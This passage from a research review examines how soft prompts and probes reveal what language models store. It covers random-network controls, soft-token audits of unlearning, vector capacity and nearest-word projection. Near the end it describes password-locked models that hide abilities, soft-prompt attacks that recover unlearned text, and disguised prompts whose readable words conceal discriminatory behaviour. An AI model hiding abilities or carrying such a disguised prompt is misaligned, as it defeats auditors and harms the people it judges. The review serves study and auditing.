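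In another control, Zhong and colleagues kept BERT's trained layers but randomised its embeddings, which removes what the network knows about individual words. For one relation, which links laws and offices to the places they apply to, OptiPrompt scored 42.8% on this network and 9.6% on the fully random one. The answer is often part of the name, as in "Governor of Tasmania". The trained layers were probably copying a word from the name into the blank, a skill BERT learned in training that requires no knowledge of the word's meaning or of the place.

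Subtracting the random network's score from BERT's may underestimate what BERT knows. BERT may well know some of the facts that a random network gets right by luck, and subtraction treats all of them as unknown. The result, 30.9%, is almost exactly what the handwritten templates scored on the same facts (30.6%), but this does not show that the trained prompts brought out nothing new.

### How much of the gain survives

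Zhong and colleagues instead sorted the facts into easy and hard. They called a fact easy if at least one of three models got it right after learning from the training facts alone. The models were naive Bayes, a BERT that started with random embeddings and a BERT that started with entirely random weights. For both BERTs, they trained all the weights, not just a prompt.

| Prompt | Accuracy on the 10,546 easy facts | Accuracy on the 23,493 hard facts |
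|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Paraphrased | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

OptiPrompt gained 34.1 points over the handwritten templates on the easy facts and 8.7 on the hard ones. There are more than twice as many hard facts, so after weighting by group size, the easy facts contribute 10.6 points to the overall gain and the hard facts 6.0. These don't add up to the average gain of 17.5 because the published averages give every relation equal weight. A little over a third of the gain therefore comes from the hard facts. For AutoPrompt, the share is about a sixth.

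Some of the surviving gain may come from facts that BERT had already stored, with the soft prompt only indicating what kind of word belongs in the blank. The handwritten template for citizenship reads "X is ___ citizen", which BERT completes with adjectives such as "Danish" when the expected answer is a country name, so it scored zero. Similarly, BERT completed "Snowdon is located in ___" with "Wales", which is true, but the expected answer was "Europe". On the hard facts, OptiPrompt raised citizenship from 0% to 39.0% and continents from 3.0% to 50.7%, and these two relations account for about 2.1 of the 8.7 points. A soft prompt isn't needed to indicate the kind of word, since the paraphrased template "X is a citizen of ___" scored 31.9% on the hard citizenship facts.

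Other cases look more like recall. With the handwritten template, BERT predicted that the Norwegian politician Francis Hagerup worked in London. With AutoPrompt it predicted Copenhagen, and with OptiPrompt it predicted Oslo, which is correct. But OptiPrompt could also make BERT's predictions worse, as when it led BERT to place Snowdon in Antarctica.

Zhong and colleagues do not conclude that BERT had stored every hard fact it got right. "Hard" only means that three particular models failed to predict the fact, and a better model might have found a pattern they missed. The sorting also doesn't show how BERT reached any single answer, which could come from the most common label, a clue in the name or a stored fact about the person. For the same reason, BERT may have stored some of the easy facts too. The handwritten templates got 41.5% of them right without any training.

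The controls are more useful for comparing models. The larger version of BERT scored 52.7% with OptiPrompt, about two points more than the smaller one. With random weights, the larger version scored slightly lower, 19.3% against 19.9%. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger BERT stores 1% or 2% more of the facts, and isn't just better at exploiting the training facts.

### Random labels for every word

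The idea of such controls came from research on probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal vectors to predict some property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. High accuracy could mean that the vectors encode the property, or that the probe learned the task during its own training.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on a control task whose answers the network can't have learned. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb, and trained the probe to predict these labels. A probe can only do this by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

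On vectors from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones right, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8% right, for a selectivity of 4.5. Because the second probe could learn almost any labelling, its accuracy on the real labels was much weaker evidence about ELMo.

Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo with an untrained network. The linear probe for parts of speech was about equally accurate on both, scoring 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on the untrained network, but selectivity was 31.4 for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network. The probe relied more on recognising individual words when it was used on the untrained network, so the similar accuracies don't show that ELMo had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

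*Probing via Prompting* applied both kinds of control to trained prefixes on GPT-2, and they gave opposite results about whether the prefix or a linear probe learned more on its own. On the untrained network, the prefix identified 13.1% of the parts of speech, mostly by picking the most common label, while the linear probe identified 38.8%. The prefix learned less by that measure, but it learned more when measured with random labels on the trained GPT-2, where it got 74.5% right and the linear probe got 48.8%.

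The researchers then tried the random labels on the untrained network, where the prefix's accuracy fell to 7.7%. Memorising arbitrary labels evidently requires both a prefix and a trained network. Tests on random weights therefore have a weakness, since a prompt may fail because a random network is hard to steer, yet still be able to feed the same information to a trained one. AutoPrompt, for example, got nothing right on the random BERT, but on the real BERT its prompts for six relations produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. Even one added word can have this effect. Changing "X has the position of ___" to "X has the position of a ___" increased how often BERT answered "bishop", the most common label, from 9.5% to 50.9%.

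So if a prompt produces the right answers on a random network, the prompt can supply them itself. Even if it fails there, the trained network may not have stored the answers. A stricter control would be a model that has learned language from text that doesn't contain the facts in question.

### Skills that need no training

These tests give different results for facts and skills. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the layers of small random transformers and trained only the input embeddings and the corresponding output table. With 1,024-dimensional vectors, the networks reached 100% accuracy on adding ten-digit numbers, adding numbers modulo 199, checking whether parentheses balance, and finding the value that had followed a given marker earlier in a sequence. Training the input embeddings alone was enough for all of these tasks except modular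 addition, where accuracy on new problems was 1.2%.

Their explanation is that a wide random network already performs many computations, and training the embeddings steers the input into a small part of the vector space where the network happens to perform the right one. With vectors of 16 coordinates instead of 1,024, accuracy on modular addition fell to 1.3%.

Random networks did poorly, however, at memorising arbitrary associations. Zhong and Andreas made up a table that assigned a random number to each pair of numbers, and trained networks to memorise it. A fully trained network memorised 80.5% of the entries, while a random network with trained embeddings memorised 4.5%. The random network had fewer trainable parameters, but it also stored less in each one, 0.41 bits compared with 2.88. The frozen layers could not already contain a made-up table, so the embeddings had to store all of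 it.

This makes success at a skill such as addition weaker evidence of what a model learned in training, since the architecture may provide much of the skill from the start. The result doesn't carry over directly to soft prompts, because Zhong and Andreas retrained the embedding of every token, including the digits, whereas a soft prompt only adds vectors next to the input and leaves the input's own embeddings unchanged.

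### Tests with other data

Changing the data can show whether prompts depend on their training examples, without using a random network. Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues tested AutoPrompt this way in *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (2023), using two collections of sentence pairs. The task in both was to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Prompts found on one collection did worse on the other, which suggests they had partly adapted to the collection and not just to the task.

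Other researchers changed which facts were tested. One revised version of LAMA leaves out facts that the subject's name gives away. Handwritten templates scored 21.8% on it, less than the 23.8% for always giving the most common answer, while OptiPrompt scored 38.4%. Another data set, WIKI-UNI, makes all answers equally common, so a prompt gains nothing by favouring one. Still, Youssef, Koraş and colleagues wrote in their 2023 survey, *Give Me the Facts!*, that it "remains unclear" whether trained prompts do better by leaking new knowledge into the model.

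### Controls in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still run such controls, though more often for probes than for soft prompts. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) tracked 12 properties of language, from parts of speech to types of named entity, through the training of two Pythia models. They reported selectivity instead of raw accuracy, using random labels for each word as Hewitt and Liang did.

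Some recent work adapts the control to the shortcut it is meant to detect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning will lead to a correct answer when transplanted. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising how early a state occurs. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but breaks any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

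Other controls are weaker evidence than they seem. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect ambition, envy, democracy and investigation in the internal vectors of seven language models. When they randomised the training labels, accuracy fell to about 50%, which they took as evidence that the probes weren't learning the concepts on their own. But they tested these probes on the original labels, where any classifier trained on random labels will score at chance, however much it could learn on its own. Hewitt and Liang's control avoids this problem by testing the probe on the same made-up labelling it was trained on. A more informative result is that a probe reached 87% for ambition from a simple average of the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, so much of the information was available from the words alone. Abdelwahab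 and colleagues also caution that part of the accuracy may be due to the probe.

The clearest recent counterpart for soft prompts is the coin-flip experiment that Genewein and colleagues ran on untrained networks. *Your Model Already Knows* compares a soft prompt with LoRA, but this can't replace a control on an untrained network, because both methods start from the same trained model and learn from the same examples.

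## Eliciting text the model never saw, and counting the soft tokens needed

Repeating a prompt search on a control model requires a model known to lack the content, and for most behaviours researchers don't have one. Nordby proposes a measure that needs only the model under study. Researchers train soft prompts of several lengths for the same behaviour and record how many vectors, or soft tokens, the model needs to perform it well. Nordby considers a behaviour natural to the model if it takes a single vector and distant if it takes hundreds. If no number of vectors produces the behaviour, there may be no input that can.

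Experiments with invented facts and random characters show that needing only a few soft tokens to elicit a text does not mean the model had already stored it, if the prompt was trained to produce that same text.

### Conditional distance

Let L(M, D, n) be the loss of model M on new examples of a task D, after training a prompt of n vectors for that task. Let T be a loss that counts as good enough. Nordby defines the conditional distance as:

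C(M, D, T) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) ≤ T

The reasoning is that the embeddings of real words serve text prediction in general, so they hold little information about any one task, whereas training packs as much information into a free vector as the model can use. If each vector holds that much, the number of vectors required to produce a behaviour should indicate how much information the model needs before it shows that behaviour. When a task has no obvious threshold, Nordby instead looks for saturation, the prompt length beyond which another vector barely lowers the loss.

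The main experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models, in small sizes from 70 million to 410 million parameters. These are some of the losses on new examples, where zero would be perfect:

| Task | Model size | No vectors | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting ordinary text | 410M | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Repeating a one-token string | 410M | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
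| Repeating a nine-token string | 410M | 15.46 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
| Finding a path on a grid | 410M | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predicting chess moves | 160M | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

No prompt improved the prediction of ordinary text. Nordby expected this, because training had already optimised the models for this. For repeating a single token, four vectors were enough to bring the loss almost to zero in all three model sizes. The nine-token string "the great and terrible meowster jones" took 64 vectors. With one vector, the largest model produced mostly the right words in a jumbled order.

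For the path task, the model read an eight-by-eight grid as text and had to list the moves from one square to another. Most of the improvement came from the first few vectors. On chess, the most distant task, the 160-million-parameter model kept improving up to 1,024 vectors, where its loss was 0.91, but it still struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suspects that these models have no real chess skill, and that the vectors repurpose scattered pieces of other machinery for surface features, such as move notation.

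The counts also depend on the chosen threshold and the training, not only on the model. Among the lengths tested on the path task, a threshold of 0.7 gives a distance of 4, a threshold of 0.6 gives 16, and no length reaches 0.5. With 16 vectors, the 410-million-parameter model did worse at repeating a five-token string than the nine-token one, which Nordby attributes to unstable training. Nordby also lacked the computing power to train most of the prompts until they stopped improving.

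For the path and chess tasks, training adjusted small networks that computed the vectors, so the number of vectors doesn't measure how much was trained. Each network computed one vector from conditions such as the players' ratings or the number of steps a path should waste. For the 410-million-parameter model, each network had over 130,000 trained parameters and produced a vector of 1,024 numbers.

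### Invented authors

Unlearning methods try to remove information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Some auditors check whether these methods work by training soft prompts to bring the removed text back. Such audits assume that a model that has really lost a fact should need more soft-prompt vectors to produce it than a model that still has it. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*.

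They used TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. One answer, for example, gives the occupations of the parents of a writer called Hina Ameen, who does not exist. A model that predates the collection can't know any of this. For each question, Chen and colleagues trained a few vectors to make the model give the known answer, and used more vectors if that failed, up to 16. They did this on models in different states and recorded the average number of vectors needed:

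| State of the model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the authors | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on the authors | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained, then put through one of seven unlearning methods | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

Llama 2 produced the facts about as easily when it had never seen them as when it had learned them. Llama 3 needed slightly fewer vectors when it had not been trained on the facts, but this control is less certain because Llama 3 came out after TOFU and may already have seen them.

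Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two models, but their results were so variable and so few that the test could have missed a true difference of one vector. The standard deviations, at 3.1 to 4.0 vectors, were as large as the averages. The largest gap on Llama 2 was 0.45 vectors, with a p-value of 0.509, which implies that the test used only about 50 results per model.

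The stronger evidence is that the search succeeded on every model. When Chen and colleagues allowed about three times as much training, one or two vectors were enough for every answer, whether or not the model had seen it. The average of about three vectors therefore depended partly on how long they trained. In a similar test on a model that was supposed to have forgotten Harry Potter, the average also varied with how they formatted the question, from 4.12 to 6.50 vectors.

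Failed unlearning would explain why the "unlearned" models needed no more vectors than the trained one, but not the result for the model that had never been trained on the authors.

Chen and colleagues then tested strings of random characters. One vector was enough to make a model produce 150 characters, and ten vectors produced more than 400. They stopped there because of the compute required, so these figures are not upper limits.

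### Room for 150 characters

A short calculation shows that the vector could have carried the whole string. Chen and colleagues drew each character from a set of 94 with equal probability, so each one carries log₂(94) ≈ 6.55 bits of information. For 150 characters, that makes:

150 × 6.55 ≈ 983 bits

An input vector for these models has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, it has room for:

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

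The string would take up 1.5% of that. The answer about Hina Ameen's parents has 71 characters and would take up less than 1%, even if every character were completely unpredictable to the model.

A model may be able to use only part of a vector's nominal capacity. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* measured the usable capacity for Llama-3.1-8B, a similar model, with sequences of random words and found about 4,500 bits per vector. That is 7% of the nominal capacity but more than four times what the 150 characters need.

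This undermines the assumption, on which conditional distance relies, that each vector is filled to capacity. If one vector can hold thousands of bits, a count of one covers everything from a behaviour that needs one bit of instruction to a page of text the model has never seen.

### What success does to the odds

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model still has a fact stored. By Bayes' rule, a successful search changes the odds like this:

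odds after = odds before × P(success if stored) / P(success if not stored)

Suppose the auditor initially thinks the fact is three times as likely to be gone as to be stored. The odds of storage are then 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. If the search would succeed 90% of the time with the fact stored and 10% of the time without it, a success multiplies the odds by 9, to 9 to 3, and raises the probability to 75%. But in Chen and colleagues' experiments with longer training, the search always succeeded, whether or not the model had seen the facts. A success then multiplies the odds by 1, so they stay at 1 to 3.

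On Llama 2, the number of vectors needed would barely change the odds that a fact is stored. The averages for the trained and untrained models differed by 0.12 vectors, about 4% of the standard deviation, so any count an auditor is likely to see would be nearly as common in either case. The count could be informative, even if success isn't, if stored facts usually took one vector and unknown ones usually took eight, because a count of one would then favour storage.

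Chen and colleagues also tested whether the vectors themselves show that a model has stored the text. They trained a classifier to distinguish vectors found on the untrained model from vectors found on the trained one. It separated its training examples, but it did not clearly assign vectors from the unlearned models to either group.

### The vector's share and the model's

When a model recites a passage from a soft prompt, some of the words come from the model's general knowledge of language. *Cramming 1568 Tokens* introduces two ways to separate this share from the vector's. Token gain is the number of tokens the model predicts correctly with the vector, minus the number it predicts correctly from the preceding text alone. Information gain does the same in bits:

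information gain = (total loss on the text without the vector) − (total loss with the vector)

The researchers trained one vector per text on three kinds of text and measured both gains. Llama-3.1-8B gave these results:

| Text | Longest text reproduced (tokens) | Token gain | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old books | 1,568 | 1,094 | 4,866 |
| Fan fiction published after October 2024 | 1,568 | 1,072 | 4,769 |
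| Random words | 792 | 623 | 4,541 |

The model could reproduce twice as much natural text as random text, but only because it could guess the next word more easily in natural text. A vector contributed nearly the same number of bits in all three cases. For example, a vector that supplies 4,800 bits could determine 1,600 tokens if the model has three bits of uncertainty about each, or 480 tokens if it has ten.

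The books were probably in the model's training data and the fan fiction could not have been, yet the results were almost identical. A vector that makes a model reproduce a page is therefore not evidence that the model was trained on that page.

The figure of 1,568 tokens slightly overstates the capacity of a single vector. The test accepted 99% accuracy and gave the model the correct preceding text at every step, even after a wrong prediction. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) had the model continue from its own output instead, and average accuracy on 1,568-token texts fell to 40%. The remaining errors tend to occur in the first two tokens, and one wrong token there disrupts everything after it. When Tarasov and colleagues lengthened the text one token at a time and required perfect reproduction throughout, a single vector was still enough to reproduce 1,438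 tokens on average.

They also found that being able to recite a text from a vector is different from being able to use that text. They trained vectors to reproduce short passages, then put each vector in front of the passage it encoded and asked Llama-3.1-8B to pick the most likely of four endings. The model got 61.9% right with the passage alone and 40.8% with the vector added. On a test where the model had to write its answers, accuracy fell to nearly zero with the trained vector, while a random vector did little harm. Blocking the model's attention to the vector in the first several layers restored normal accuracy but ruined the recitation. So even when an auditor's vector makes a model state a fact, the model may not be able to do anything else with that fact.

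Vectors trained to reproduce the same text often lie far apart, and a blend of two of them doesn't reliably reproduce it. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens*, the model always made errors somewhere along the straight line between two vectors that each reproduced the text perfectly.

These measurements also make it harder to compare models by conditional distance, because larger models can usually extract more from a vector, whatever it contains. One vector holds 65 tokens of random words for the smallest Pythia model tested and 792 for Llama-3.1-8B. Tarasov and colleagues cut an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model down to its first few layers, retrained it briefly, and found that one vector could reproduce 119 tokens with one layer, 304 with four and 625 with eight. Nordby observes that larger models tend to need fewer vectors for a task and suggests that the task is easier to specify to them, but the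 lower count may only mean that they extract more from each vector.

Capacity doesn't explain all of Nordby's counts, though. A single vector can make the 410-million-parameter Pythia model reproduce 96 tokens of a book, so one vector could have held the nine-token string. Nordby's prompts needed 64 because it is harder to start the repetition after any preceding text and keep it going, and because training was short.

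### One string or many unseen inputs

Chen and colleagues trained a separate prompt on each target answer. They describe this as an extreme case of prompt tuning, in which the model unsurprisingly outputs what the prompt was trained to produce. Nordby instead trained one prompt on many examples and measured the loss on others. A defender of conditional distance can therefore fairly reply that the results on invented authors show only what happens in the extreme case.

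The reply is strong because a prompt can't recite answers it was never trained on. At 16 bits per number, 64 vectors for the 410-million-parameter model can hold about a million bits, but this capacity didn't improve the prediction of ordinary text. Storing particular passages doesn't help when the test passages are always new. If a prompt trained on some sums gives the right answers to others, it can't have simply memorised those answers.

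Success on new inputs does not show what a prompt learned. Nordby's chess prompts cut the loss by more than half on games outside their training data, but the model could barely produce a legal move. In tests of fact-recall prompts for BERT, giving the most common answer was enough to get many unseen facts right.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show how easily this happens even with invented facts. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and retrained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on up to 500 of them. Its accuracy rose significantly on the remaining questions, which were about different people whose facts it had never seen. The questions must contain patterns that give some answers away. They retrained the model's weights rather than a prompt, but a soft prompt trained on the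 same questions could pick up the same patterns.

Feng and colleagues also estimated how much information a prompt made of real tokens could hold. An earlier audit had used a search to find a 100-token prompt that raised an unlearned model's score on a multiple-choice biology test to nearly 55%. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, a prompt of that length can carry about 1,500 bits. The test has about 1,300 questions with four options each, and Feng and colleagues estimate that specifying the correct answers would take 1,430 bits, so the prompt could in principle have contained those answers.

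The prompt's having enough room to hold the answers is weaker evidence here than it was for the random strings, because the search had used fewer than ten of the questions and it isn't clear how the answers to the other 1,290 would have got into the prompt. In a follow-up test, Feng and colleagues trained a model on all the answers and then optimised a prompt on that model with seven questions. The prompt raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as proof that a prompt can inject knowledge, but the prompt may only have made the model better at choosing letters. With a prompt of this kind, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when it only had to pick a letter and 26.3% when it had to write the answer out.

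### Limiting the search

If the trouble is that a prompt has room for the content, one remedy is to give it less room. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, do this for passages of text. They search for the shortest prompt of real tokens that makes a model output a passage exactly, and count the passage as memorised only if it is longer than the prompt:

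compression ratio = (tokens in the passage) / (tokens in the shortest prompt found)

A ratio above 1 is hard to get by accident because there are far fewer shorter prompts than passages. If the model always picks the most likely next token, each prompt produces only one output. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^n possible passages of n tokens but only about V^(n−1) shorter prompts, so at most about one random passage in V can have a shorter prompt that produces it. For the Pythia models, that is about one in 50,000. The same argument places almost no limit on soft prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, one vector has nominal room for about 3,860 arbitrary tokens, so comparing the number of vectors with the number of tokens would make nearly any text look memorised.

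Natural text is more predictable than random text, so Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested news sentences published after the models were trained. They found no prompt shorter than the text it had to elicit, either for these sentences or for 100 random sequences. For the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, they found such prompts for almost half of the famous quotations they tested.

This restores the evidence that Chen and colleagues' result took away. If the true success rate for unseen text were 3%, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be only about 5%. If the success rate is 3% without storage and 50% with it, a success multiplies the odds of storage by about 17. The failure rate in this calculation comes from random sequences. The news sentences would be a fairer comparison, but they gave the same result.

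Failing to find a short prompt is weaker evidence than finding one, because the search may miss a short prompt that exists, and a model can store a passage and still need a long prompt to produce it. Some short prompts also produce long texts that the model hasn't stored. Schwarzschild and colleagues give the example of a request to count from 1 to 1,000, which the model can carry out without having memorised that list.

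For skills, researchers have begun to count bits instead of vectors. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a chosen level of performance. This is close to Nordby's definition, with program length in place of n. Programs of a few kilobytes were enough to adapt trained models to mathematics, translation and following instructions. A single soft prompt vector of 4,096 numbers takes up 8 kilobytes, so counting vectors for such a model is a coarse way to measure distances of this size.

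If a very small update is enough for a model to do a task well, that can be strong evidence that the model already had the skill. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained 13 numbers inside a language model with about eight billion parameters and reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The 13 numbers occupy 26 bytes, as much as 26 letters of plain text. That is too little to hold a method for solving word problems, so nearly all of the skill must have been in the model already. The same reasoning applies to soft prompts, although this experiment changed the model's weights instead of its input. The result also depended on reinforcement learning. Training on worked examples needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance, so the smallest update that works depends on the training method as well as the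 model.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count the information that training extracts from the examples, and leave aside how much the trained numbers could hold. Their measure adds up, over all the training examples, how much worse the model did on each one when it first met it than the finished model does on new examples:

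excess description length = sum over examples of (loss at first sight − final loss on new examples)

Two models might both start by guessing on a yes-or-no task, at a loss of 1 bit per answer, and end at 0.1 bits after 10,000 examples. The first reaches 0.1 after ten examples and stays there, so its loss above 0.1 adds up to 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits. The second improves steadily throughout, so its total is 10,000 × 0.45 = 4,500 bits. The first needed only a hint, while the second had to learn the task from the data. *Bits That Count* applies this measure to language models and finds that a few bits from a single example can sometimes unlock a large part of a model's best performance.

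Random labels score near zero on this measure because learning them doesn't help with new examples. That is the right result for a measure of general skill, but it means the measure doesn't apply to a prompt trained to produce one string, since there are no new examples to test it on.

### Controls for the content and for the search

Limiting the search reduces the chance that a prompt supplies the answer, and testing on new inputs rules out simple recitation. Only a control can show how often the search succeeds when the content is absent, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. The experiments on invented authors and new fan fiction suggest an easy control, which is to run the same search on the same model for text of the same kind that it can't have seen. This avoids the problem with random networks, which may be harder to steer than trained ones.

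The control must be as difficult as the real target. If the control text is less predictable, the search will do worse on it for reasons unrelated to storage. For a skill such as chess, there may be no suitable control, because nobody can write a new version of chess that is equally hard and shares nothing with what the model has learned. Auditors face a similar difficulty with image models that developers have edited to forget an object.

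A failed search needs the opposite control, a model known to have the ability. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to hide a known ability unless the input contained a password, then tested methods for bringing it out. If a method misses an ability known to be present, its failure on another model is poor evidence that the ability is absent.

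## Translating a soft prompt into its nearest words

Controls can show whether a model had stored what a soft prompt brings out, but not whether the prompt's vectors correspond to a named concept. The simplest way to look for a name is to replace each vector with the closest real word and read the result. Khashabi and colleagues showed that this can be misleading by training soft prompts that did well on one task while their nearest words spelled out almost any text the researchers chose.

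### What counts as nearest

Nearest-word projection turns a soft prompt of L vectors into a text of L tokens. For each vector p_i, Khashabi and colleagues choose:

nearest word to p_i = the token v with the highest p_i · e_v

Here e_v is the token's embedding, and the dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. GPT-2, the model they studied, uses the same calculation and embedding table in its last layer to score possible next words.

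Lester and colleagues used cosine similarity instead, which ignores the lengths of the vectors. Straight-line distance is another option, and the choice of measure can change which word is nearest. In the toy vocabulary of "salt", "moon" and "briefly", the trained vector (1.16, 0.86) was nearest to "salt" by distance. If we add a fourth word at (3, 3), "salt" is still nearest by distance, at 1.20 compared with 2.82 for the new word. But the new word has the higher dot product (6.06 compared with 2.32) and the higher cosine similarity (0.99 compared with 0.80).

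All these rules produce a word even when none is near. The conciseness prompt, for example, translates to "London" at a cosine similarity of only 0.09. A closer match isn't necessarily more informative. The musical glyph was nearest to all the arithmetic vectors, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8.

### Solving one task while spelling out another

Khashabi and colleagues proposed what they call the Prompt Waywardness hypothesis. It holds that for any task and any target text, some soft prompt performs almost as well as the best one of the same length, yet projects exactly to that text. To look for such prompts, they added a second term to the usual training loss:

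loss = task loss + γ × (sum of |p_i − e_i|² over all positions) / L

In this formula, e_i is the embedding of the target text's i-th token, and γ sets how strongly the vector p_i is pulled toward it. At γ = 0 this is ordinary prompt tuning, while a very large γ would fix every p_i at e_i and ruin performance on the task. Most of the experiments used γ = 0.01.

The researchers used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They chose 62 target texts that were irrelevant to the tasks, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection of text. For each target text, they trained one prompt with anchors and one without, both of the same length and both starting at the embeddings of the target text. They repeated this with three random seeds.

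They measured how well the projected words matched the target with an F1 score, which counts shared words and penalises both missing and extra ones. These are the averages over all the texts:

| Task | Accuracy without anchors | Accuracy with anchors | Relative loss | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative (SST-2) | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five grades (SST-5) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
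| News topics (AGNews) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentences (Subj) | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs (TREC) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

On every task but TREC, the prompts lost at most 2% of their accuracy and matched at least 94% of the target text, which usually means one wrong word. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that TREC differed because effective prompts for it are hard to learn. Pulling the prompts more strongly toward the target text produced almost complete overlap on SST-2 and AGNews and lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

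One soft prompt classified news with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another, whose nearest words were a line of C++ code, graded film reviews about as well as an unanchored prompt.

On all five tasks, anchoring a prompt to instructions for another task lowered accuracy more than anchoring it to random sentences did. The average drops were 2.2% and 0.6%, respectively. This may be because a prompt held close to an instruction still makes the model follow that instruction slightly, which training has to counteract.

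The nearest words sometimes reflected the task as well. In a prompt for grading film reviews, "terrible sheep" appeared in place of the target phrase "passive sheep", and a news prompt gained the word "Category". These words resemble the answer labels that Lester and colleagues found near their trained vectors. They may reveal something about a task, but a reader who doesn't know the task can't tell them from the other words.

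If nearest words described what a prompt does, a prompt should work best when held near a true description of its task. Khashabi and colleagues wrote five such descriptions for each task and repeated the training with them. Performance fell by 1.6% on average, about the same as the 1.4% for irrelevant text. The drop was larger with true descriptions on Subj (4.1% compared with 1.5%) and smaller on TREC (0.5% compared with 2.3%), but with five descriptions per task, these differences may be due to chance.

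Longer prompts were easier to disguise. With four vectors, anchored news prompts that kept their accuracy matched less than 60% of the target text. With 14 or more, they matched nearly all of it and lost little accuracy. Prompts for larger models were also easier to disguise. On SST-2, prompts that matched over 98% of the target text lost 1.2% of their accuracy on the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) but 0.2% on the largest (1.5 billion). Khashabi and colleagues tested the effect of model size on one task and one family of models. If the trend continues, nearest words would be even less reliable for current models, which are far larger.

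### Why one word covers many behaviours

A real word has one embedding, but it is the nearest word to infinitely many vectors. If a sphere around the word has a radius of half the distance to its closest neighbour in the vocabulary, every vector inside the sphere is closer to this word than to any other. Khashabi and colleagues prove this for every distance metric.

Their own projection uses the dot product, which isn't a true distance, so the proof doesn't strictly cover it. The conclusion still holds for any word the projection can return, because doubling a vector doubles all its dot products and so doesn't change which is highest. But the projection may never return some words, because if a word's embedding lies between those of other words, one of the others always has a dot product at least as high.

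Projection misleads only when vectors that share a nearest word make the model behave differently. In the toy example, every vector within 1.41 of "salt" has "salt" as its nearest word by distance. The vectors (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) are both 0.5 from "salt", but the model gives a short answer 98% of the time with the first and less than 0.001% of the time with the second.

Real networks have much more room for such differences. A soft prompt enters before the first layer, so every layer can magnify a small change in it, and deeper networks can compute more complicated functions. Khashabi and colleagues offer this as the intuition behind their result, and the trend with model size fits it. But larger GPT-2 models have longer vectors as well as more layers, so the experiment can't show that depth is responsible.

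### Whether ordinary training produces such prompts

Khashabi and colleagues started each prompt at the target text and constrained it to stay close to that text during training. Their results therefore show that misleading prompts exist, but not that ordinary training finds them.

One of their concerns is deliberate deception, which requires only that soft prompts with misleading nearest words exist. They imagine a company selling a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. The prompt could discriminate against a minority while its nearest words described a fair procedure, and a customer who tested it on a few applications might not notice. Bailey and colleagues also warn that because nobody can read soft prompts, the prompts could make deployed models vulnerable to malicious manipulation.

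Evidence about how to read an honestly trained prompt has to come from training without anchors. Zhang and colleagues trained prompts this way for six models, and most vectors still had their starting token as the nearest word, even in the five models where they had moved far from it.

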